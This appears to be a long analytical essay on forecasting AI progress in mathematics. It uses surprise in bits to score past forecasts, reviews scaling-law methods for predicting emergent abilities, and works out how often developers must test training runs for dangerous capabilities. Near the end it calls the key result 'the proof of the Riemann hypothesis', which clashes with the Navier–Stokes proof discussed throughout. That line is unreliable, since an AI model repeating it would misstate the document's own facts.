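The most useful experiment would give GPT‑6 Astra the same 4,000 problems and the same three hours for each, with no access to anything published since the release. A success rate of 4% or 5% would mean the new model had improved on an ability Astra already had. If Astra solved none, its average success rate would very probably be below 0.1%, and the case for a new ability would be strong. Outsiders could run this experiment with the full list of problems and a version of Astra trained before October.

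Only OpenAI can test whether the ability appeared suddenly. It kept training the model during the Navier–Stokes effort and moved its agents to a newer version, so it presumably has several saved copies from 28 August onwards. It could run each copy on the same problems, including some that are easier than open research problems and have known but unpublished solutions, to see whether the success rate rose steadily or jumped.

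To find out whether size was the cause, OpenAI would have to give the new further training to a smaller pretrained model and the old further training to the new pretrained model. If the smaller model with the new training solved nearly as many problems, most of the improvement came from the training. For Navier–Stokes, the informative comparison is between 10,000 copies of Astra and 10,000 copies of the new model, both without the Euler solution or staff advice on which version of the problem to pursue.

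## Were the results surprising, and to whom?

The last of the four claims is that nobody could have foreseen the new ability. Since 2021, forecasters have recorded dated predictions about AI and mathematics, some with money at stake, so we can check who foresaw what. Most of the predictions were too low, often by a lot. One was almost exactly right, and a few were too high.

### Surprise in bits

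How much an event surprises someone depends on the probability they gave it beforehand. If that probability was p, the surprise is usually measured as −log₂(p) bits. A coin landing heads carries one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. The writer Benjamin Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 at 7%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he calls that estimate "woefully off". When OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof arrived in September 2026, it carried about 3.8 bits of surprise for Todd, a little less than four heads in a row.

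How far such an event should change someone's mind depends on what they thought possible before. Suppose there are only two views of AI. On the optimistic one, a solution by the end of 2027 has a 50% chance, and on the sceptical one it has a 2% chance. Three people who lean differently between the two will react differently:

| Belief in the optimistic view before | Probability they give a solution | Surprise | Belief in the optimistic view after |
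|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 5.3 bits | 20% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 3.9 bits | 74% |
| 50% | 26% | 1.9 bits | 96% |

The proof multiplies everyone's odds on the optimistic view by 25. The person in the top row is the most surprised but still thinks the sceptics are probably right. The person in the middle row, whose forecast is close to Todd's, now thinks the optimistic view is more likely. If both views had put the chance of a proof at 7%, it would have carried the same 3.8 bits of surprise but given no reason to prefer either view.

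Surprise is also different from a departure from a trend. If a score that has risen by ten points a year rises by thirty in one year, someone who gave that jump a 60% chance, perhaps after hearing about a new training method, will hardly be surprised. And a score that stays on its trend will surprise anyone who expected it to level off.

### The forecasts that Minerva beat

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had created the MATH test, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Hypermind's professional forecasters competed for $5,000 per question. The best MATH score was then 6.9%, and they expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Minerva scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions.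 Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of resistance to doctored images.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may have made some of them look more certain than they were. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that used software without that limit. Samotsvety put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, four years later. Steinhardt himself had thought Hypermind's figure for 2025, just over 50%, was surprisingly high.

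Minerva's result came out on the day of the forecasts' deadline. Had the deadline been one day earlier, the record would have been about 7% and the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Predicting the best published score therefore partly means predicting when someone will publish.

The forecasts for the following year were better. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the distribution Steinhardt had published a year before. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judges that the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. *Superforecasters*, generalists with a strong forecasting record, did worse than AI experts in a 2022 tournament. At first they gave only a 5% chance to MATH scores above 55%, apparently because they hadn't heard of Minerva. Overall, though, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions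 that had been settled by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Steinhardt had published reasons as well as numbers, so readers could check the reasoning behind the forecast. Most of the expected sources of improvement did appear. But Steinhardt had calculated the benefit of adding parameters while holding the training data constant, forgetting that developers usually increase both.

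### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, had long disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually or very suddenly. In November 2021 they looked for a nearer event they also disagreed about, and found the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

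Christiano and Yudkowsky bet reputation instead of money. If their probabilities of an AI winning gold were exactly 8% and 16%, a gold medal would carry 3.6 bits of surprise for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky, so Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky could gain more because both of them expected the AI to fail.

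Christiano wrote down in advance what a gold medal would show. It would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than "a slow march of smooth ML scaling" does. It would also raise Christiano's probability of a very sudden transformation from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The second change doubles the odds, which is one bit of evidence. But a gold medal would be weak evidence about extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in this one.

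Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky treated the bet as a clean test of gradual progress. Yudkowsky's general view, as Christiano describes it, was that the future is hard to predict, and a gold medal would be some evidence for that. In the comments, Yudkowsky stressed that they had settled on the Olympiad only after discussing events that better fitted Christiano's view of gradual progress, such as the world economy doubling within four years.

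Google's and OpenAI's systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. Others were less surprised. When a play-money market on the question opened in 2022, one trader reported pushing the probability down from 58% to 40%. If the probability was 58%, the gold medal carries only 0.8 bits of surprise. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet its writer made with real money.

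By 2025 there was also a trend, since Google DeepMind's systems had solved four of the six problems in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that people could learn little about progress from the medal. The five problems the systems solved happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, the same models might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won the bet. The bet was therefore a reasonably good test of a forecast made in 2021 but a poor measure of what changed in 2025.

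### A forecast that was almost exactly right

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard math problems, written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. When AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, the best AI score on FrontierMath was 2.0%. It rose to 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

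That forecast was impressively accurate, but partly because two errors offset each other. Epoch AI's analysis of the survey found that the median forecast before o3 was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was around 10% too high. The 421 respondents were also unusual. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

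On four other benchmarks, the same forecasters guessed too low three times and too high once. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 88%, but the best model reached 80.9%. Their ranges for FrontierMath were reasonable, as 76.5% of their 80% intervals contained the result. They did much worse on the combined revenue of three AI companies. Their median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure reached $30.4 billion.

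Some forecasters expected too much from AI in mathematics. A snapshot of the prediction market *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* shows an expected score of 55%. An Epoch AI analyst had expected more than 50% and considered even 75% reasonable. Outside mathematics, the best-known overestimate is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Its makers estimate in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that actual progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

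### How far off the open problems seemed

AI has progressed on unsolved mathematics much faster than experts forecast. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium rank was about 2054. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from experts in industry, universities and policy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

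A median date doesn't reveal what probability people gave to 2026, but a rough conversion is possible. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about 4% by September 2026, or 4.7 bits of surprise. The LEAP figure implies about 5%, or 4.3 bits. The two groups' median dates would be about 17 years apart, yet the proof should have surprised them almost equally. (Anyone who expected the chance to start low and grow would have been more surprised than this.)

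The wording of the question matters too. For Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. The question requires the system to operate independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. OpenAI's staff steered the Navier–Stokes effort, so even a published version might not count. LEAP's question allows human help, and its experts still didn't expect success nearly so soon.

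LEAP also asked about FrontierMath. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The score passed 32% before the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Whether the FrontierMath results were surprising therefore depends a good deal on which forecasts they are compared with.

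### Was 2026 an acceleration?

Scores on FrontierMath rose by 39 percentage points from late 2024 to the end of 2025, then by another 53 in about nine months. Percentage points understate progress near both ends of the scale. A one-point gain from 1% to 2% doubles the number of problems solved, and one from 98% to 99% halves the number failed.

The *log-odds* of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoids most of the compression. It is zero at 50% and rises by about 0.7 whenever the ratio of right answers to wrong ones doubles. It also fits the formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, in which the log-odds of solving any given problem rise linearly with ability.

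| Date | Score | Log-odds | How the test differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2.0% | −3.89 | Early tests |
| December 2024 (o3) | 24% | −1.15 | OpenAI's own test |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.38 | Epoch AI's test |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.75 | After Epoch AI had corrected the problems |

In log-odds, the step from 2.0% to 40.7% is 3.5, and the step from 40.7% to 94% is 3.1. The rise is nearly a straight line, though the second step took less time, so the monthly rate rose from about 0.27 to 0.35. But someone who starts from o3's 24% sees a step of only 0.8 during 2025, followed by one of 3.1, so the monthly rate seems to rise more than fivefold.

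The forecast also depends on the starting point. At the end of 2025, someone extending the line from 2.0% would have predicted about 89% for September 2026, while someone extending it from 24% would have predicted about 55%. The result would have seemed roughly on trend to one and very surprising to the other.

These scores don't all cover the same problems. o3's 24% came from OpenAI's own test, possibly on a set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was about 18.7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records that the number of tokens a model could use rose tenfold in November 2025, shortly before the 40.7% score.

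A larger change followed in June 2026, when an audit found errors in 42% of all the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed ones in the main set of 300. If models could never get credit on a faulty problem, a perfect model would have scored about 57% on the old version. Epoch AI hadn't suspected so many errors. By late 2025, 57% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model. At that point, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* allowed for an error rate of 10% and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard.

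The corrections could account for much of the apparent leap in 2026. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version, a record according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new one. But a model that solved 50% of all the old problems could have solved as much as 87% of the sound ones. The June issue of *The Epoch Brief* reports that scores rose across the board on the new version, while the ranking of models stayed similar.

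Applying the same extreme correction to the whole series turns 40.7% into 71%, and 2.0% into 3.5%. The steps in log-odds become 4.2 and 1.9, so on these figures progress slowed in 2026 rather than accelerating. Measured from o3, the acceleration shrinks from fivefold to twofold. The true figures probably lie between the corrected and uncorrected ones, because models may have got some of the faulty problems right. The FrontierMath scores therefore can't establish that progress in mathematics accelerated in 2026. They do show that models came to solve nearly all of the test's problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the corrected version.

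None of this rescues Todd's forecast. The score passed 32% on the old version, errors included, with a year to spare.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames part of the miss on thinking in percentage points. On a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, and Todd hadn't fully taken this in. This explains the miss well for FrontierMath, where scores had already risen from near zero, but much less well for MATH. In log-odds, the MATH forecast of 12.7% was 0.7 above the existing record, while Minerva's score was 2.6 above it. With only a few low scores to go on, even a forecaster who used log-odds would have had no trend to extend.

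Forecasting from the shape of a curve doesn't always help either. Some of the AI Digest respondents who expected a score of about 90% on SWE-bench Verified argued that the benchmark had reached the steep part of its S-curve and would soon be close to its limit. The score reached only 80.9%.

Todd also expected a partial return to an older trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between what the two rates implied. The uncertainty was reasonable, but if the old trend leads to 30% and the new one to 90%, then 60% is wrong in both cases. A forecast that reflects the uncertainty needs a range wide enough to include both. People rarely give such ranges. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure of, and on one question about programming contests the ranges were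 so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the right answer.

For the open problems, it mattered more how large a gap people expected between hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and problems that need a new idea. Todd thought the gap might be large. Epoch AI keeps a separate collection of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. GPT-5.4 Pro solved the first of these in March 2026, a problem from the tier Epoch AI calls "moderately interesting". Navier–Stokes followed six months later. So there does seem to have been a gap, but models crossed it in months rather than the decades allowed by people who expected the Millennium problems to be solved in the 2040s or 2050s.

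The mathematician Daniel Litt predicted part of this. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt expected AI to settle mildly interesting conjectures within a year, and thought that the models of the time could already solve some of them given something like a million attempts. This forecast required rare successes to become common, but no new kind of ability, and it was far more modest than what happened.

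### Forecasts that look good afterwards

Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The forecast was correct, but it is harder to say how much credit Schmidt deserves, because neither man gave a probability that could be used to score their predictions.

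In April 2025 Schmidt also predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. That didn't happen, and Todd found no large effect on employment even by October 2026. Someone who expects very fast change everywhere will be right wherever it happens. To judge whether Schmidt knew something particular about mathematics, we would need to see all of Schmidt's predictions, including the wrong ones.

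Hindsight can distort explanations too. After Minerva, one commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that a score of 80% on MATH should have been given more than a 5% chance, because few methods had been tried and because scores on an older language test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The argument is sensible, but the commenter admitted to making it only after seeing the result. The straight line through FrontierMath's log-odds has the same problem, because it is much easier to choose a scale and starting point once the last score is known.

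A fairer test is whether forecasters who have corrected a mistake do better on the next question. Todd claims to have corrected the errors about curves and trends by the end of 2025. LEAP later asked about the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Todd predicted six hours. AI had reached three hours by April, and in October Todd's prediction seemed on track.

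## Can an ability be forecast before it appears?

Forecasters in surveys and bets rely largely on judgement. Researchers have also tried to predict abilities with formulas fitted to results from smaller or earlier models. These formulas can work very well when models already have an ability to some degree, but much less well when no model has shown it.

### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems. The *pass rate* on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, using at most a thousandth of its compute, and measured their pass rates. The company then fitted the formula

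−mean(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the mean is over problems. This is the same form that Hu and colleagues found for success rates and model size.

With invented numbers, suppose that the left side is 4.0 for a model with a millionth of the final compute, and that each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by a fifth:

| Share of the final compute | −mean(log pass rate) | Typical pass rate |
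|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| 1/100,000 | 3.20 | 4.1% |
| 1/10,000 | 2.56 | 7.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1 (forecast) | 1.05 | 35% |

OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

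The six groups left out the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the test. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore showed how quickly rare successes become common, but it didn't cover the problems on which GPT-4 was most likely to show something new.

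The same report includes a trend that would have misled anyone who extended it. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models did worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed the decline.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

Many later methods work in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict loss from compute, then a second curve to turn loss into accuracy. The second curve is often S-shaped, for example

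accuracy = 1/(1 + exp((L − L₀)/s))

where L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy reaches 50%, and s sets how gradual the rise is. Take L₀ = 1.90 and s = 0.02, and suppose that the actual loss turns out 0.04 lower than forecast, an error of about 2%:

| Forecast loss | Forecast accuracy | Actual loss | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 0.005% | 2.06 | 0.03% |
| 1.92 | 27% | 1.88 | 73% |
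| 1.78 | 99.8% | 1.74 | 99.97% |

The error makes little difference where the curve is flat, but in the middle it changes the forecast from mostly failure to mostly success.

Finding the steep part in advance is harder still. Suppose the best existing model has a loss of 2.05 and scores zero on 200 questions. That score would occur about nine times in ten if L₀ were 1.90 and almost certainly if L₀ were 1.80, so the test can't separate the two cases. Yet under the illustrative scaling law L(C) = 1.5 + C^(−0.1), reaching a loss of 1.80 takes about 18 times as much compute as reaching 1.90.

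The second curve also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even when their size and architecture differ, if they share the same pretraining data. Developers often change the data between generations, so a curve fitted to one generation may not fit the next.

### How often the curves are regular

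In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often accuracy follows a simple curve in loss, using 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

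The 39% comes from one set of models and tasks, so the share could be quite different for others. Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes in set-up could change the shape of the curve. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance went up and down in one study and improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer options. The text used to measure loss mattered too. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

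A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Forecasting only the correct option's probability is therefore not enough to forecast the score, as Schaeffer and other colleagues explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, each gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly.

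A model can assign a higher probability to the correct answer than before and still start choosing a wrong one. If the correct option's probability rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong option's rises from 1% to 6%, a model that picks the more probable option will switch from the correct answer to the wrong one.

The team measured this with five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other options, the share fell to about 40%, and accuracy tracked compute even less closely. The Brier score didn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the wrong options. The errors don't cancel out over many questions either. A better forecast would need to predict the probability of each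 wrong option on each question, which can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct answer.

Abilities were still hard to forecast in 2026. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the training closely, but that this pattern frequently breaks down across the varied training methods used in practice. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes reliable prediction of task performance as a continuing challenge.

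### Using many public models at once

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined 77 models from 21 families to get more points on each curve than one developer's few model sizes provide. The models differed greatly in how efficiently they had used compute, so the team compared them by their scores on standard benchmarks rather than by compute.

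Those scores turned out to be highly correlated. Three combined measures, roughly general ability, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and general ability alone for nearly 80%. If S stands for a model's three measures, the method assumes that

S = θ·log C + ν

log-odds of success on a new task = β·S + α

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some families get more ability from the same compute. The constants β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family.

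Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. They did this for four tasks from Wei and colleagues' catalogue of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, and their predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. In May 2024, before some of the newer models existed, they also published predictions that held up well on 20 of them, including one with 405 billion parameters.

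This is strong evidence that some apparently sudden abilities follow a smooth curve. But the weaker models used to fit the curve already scored slightly better than chance. Ruan and colleagues had to cut their usual limit to a quarter for the two arithmetic tasks because it included so many models with near-perfect scores.

The method also needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks. Before the model exists, a forecaster has to predict those scores from compute, using the trend line for the model's family, and a new training method can shift that line. The paper's results are less secure for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The method accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from weaker models, but one of the two agent tests checked predictions for GPT-4 alone, and the other for only GPT-4 and Claude 2.

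### Bringing the threshold forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case in which every existing model performs near chance. They *fine-tuned* small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt. With more training examples, success began at a still higher loss.

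Like Du and colleagues, the team assumed a threshold η in loss, below which performance rises, here in a straight line:

performance = B + A·max(η − L, 0)

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

η(D) = k·(log D)^a + c

They fitted the constants to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. To predict a threshold for models without fine-tuning, they then reduced D, the amount of data, to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

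To test the method, they used saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all at chance on four benchmarks, and checked the predictions against larger models from the same family. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss. The team then removed the later copies to see how early a prediction was possible:

| Benchmark | How far ahead the prediction worked, in compute |
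|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's coding score from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but small models could already code. A forecast that reaches only four times the compute would not have extended from GPT-3's second-largest version to its largest, which used thirteen times as much.

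The margin of error is also large compared with how far ahead the method predicts. Snell and colleagues applied it to APPS, a difficult programming test on which Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that models would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has tested this, because Meta didn't train such a model on the same data. At that rate of conversion, an error of 0.1 in loss, which still counts as a successful prediction, corresponds to nearly a factor of three in parameters.

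Fine-tuning needs examples of the task done well, which developers have for school mathematics and ordinary code but not for a theorem that nobody has proved. Snell and colleagues also suspect the method may work less well for agents that must combine many skills. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model, or draw out an ability the model already has.

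### Extending trends over time

Companies now rarely publish the compute behind their models, so many forecasts use release dates instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. The method uses the same S-shaped formula as Epoch AI's mathematics index, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

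score = σ(a·(A − D))

Here A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's sharpness. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The approach comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists use to compare people who took different tests.

The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used neither dates nor compute, yet the abilities of the best models rose in nearly a straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65 on this scale, which differs from that of the published ECI.

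Ho and colleagues also converted ability into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·A − 4.58)

This gives about three hours for GPT-5, fairly close to the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured. Adding 0.55 a year for the fifteen months from GPT-5's release to November 2026 gives about 38 hours. The uncertainty in the yearly rate alone gives a range of 24 to 66 hours.

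METR updated its measurements that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. So the extrapolation from GPT-5 was about right.

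Some of that may be luck. Extending a trend over time ignores what causes it, so the forecast can't account for a change in how developers train models. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have been slightly too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have advanced on the ECI at about twice the earlier rate since October 2025.

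METR's time horizon is hard to measure precisely. METR gives the same software tasks to skilled people and to AI agents, then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the time people needed (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). By May 2026, the existing tasks had become too easy for the models, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. METR (2026) also reported in March that fixing one mistake in its analysis had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The November update added much longer tasks.

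A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a time horizon that doubles steadily does not necessarily mean that the underlying ability is growing steadily.

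The average also hides large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only its horizon couldn't have predicted which tasks fell into which group.

### When every model scores zero

The methods need different things, so they fail differently on a task that no model has yet done:

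| Method | What it needs | What it can say if every score is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Power law for the pass rate | A success on each problem from every small model | Nothing, unless many more attempts turn up successes |
| Loss, then accuracy | Some scores on the rising part of the curve | That loss is probably still above the steep part |
| Many public models | Some models slightly above chance | Very little about where the rise begins |
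| Fine-tuning | Worked examples, and success after fine-tuning | A rough threshold, up to about four times the compute ahead |
| Epoch index | Some scores above zero on the benchmark | A minimum difficulty, if the sharpness is known |
| Time horizon | The time people need, and similar tasks with known results | A rough date for tasks of that kind |

Suppose the best model scores under 1% on a new benchmark. The Epoch index's formula then implies that the benchmark's difficulty exceeds the model's ability by at least 4.6/a. If a is 5, that gap is 0.92 units, so a score of 50% is at least 20 months away at 0.55 units a year. If a is 20, it could be only 5 months away. When every score is zero, nobody can estimate a, and no value of a sets an upper limit on the wait. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks for this reason. That would make forecasts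 too late, which is more dangerous than too early when the ability is harmful.

The time horizon can give a better forecast because it uses results from other tasks. Even if no model has completed a four-week software task, two doublings from a time horizon of one work week suggest an even chance of success in about seven months. But the method can't give a date for solving an open problem in mathematics, because nobody has solved it and so nobody knows how long it takes. It also can't be applied safely to work that is very different from software tasks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A trend fitted to software tasks doesn't show when models will produce useful designs.

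### How often to test, and how much margin to leave

If developers can only roughly predict when a dangerous ability will appear, they need to test during training and act before the model reaches that point. Suppose fine-tuning can give warning of an ability once a model has had a quarter of the compute at which the ability is expected to appear, and that this estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. In the worst case, the ability appears at only twice the compute at which the warning first became possible.

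During a run at constant speed, compute grows in proportion to the number of days. If a test on day t finds nothing, the warning could become possible just afterwards, and the ability could appear by day 2t. The next test's result must be ready before then. METR says that its evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, so if a test takes two weeks, the next one must start by day 2t − 14. For a run of 100 days with a first test on day 20, the later tests must start by days 26, 38 and 62. If the developer pauses training during each test, they must start by days 40 and 80.

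Tests therefore need to be most frequent early in a run, when compute doubles within days and monthly tests would be much too far apart. If the warning comes at only half the final compute, as it nearly did for CommonsenseQA, an error of a factor of two leaves no advance notice, and no testing schedule can guarantee a warning in time. The developer then has to leave a margin in ability instead, for example by acting when a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts or does an easier version of the dangerous task.

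This calculation covers only one pretraining run, and its estimate may not hold for the next because chance differences between runs can move the threshold. A developer would also need to retest the model after each later change to its training, tools or inference compute, with at least as many attempts and as much help as a determined user could give it.

A safety rule from 2026 shows how much the choice of margin matters. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes the company's progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly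 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

If uncertainty stays in the same proportion, a company that waits until the bottom of the interval reaches 2 will act when its best estimate is about 3.1, while one that acts as soon as the top reaches 2 will do so at about 1.3. The second, more cautious rule gives much more time to respond but will raise more false alarms. Ho and colleagues' method usually needed two to three months of simulated data to detect a doubling in the pace of progress, and in simulations with no acceleration, it still reported a doubling 38% of the time.

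## Does success in mathematics and code predict success elsewhere?

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a company chose the right strategy or a teacher explained fractions well. Anyone forecasting what AI will do in such work therefore has to decide how much a result like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should count as evidence.

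### General reasoning or easy practice

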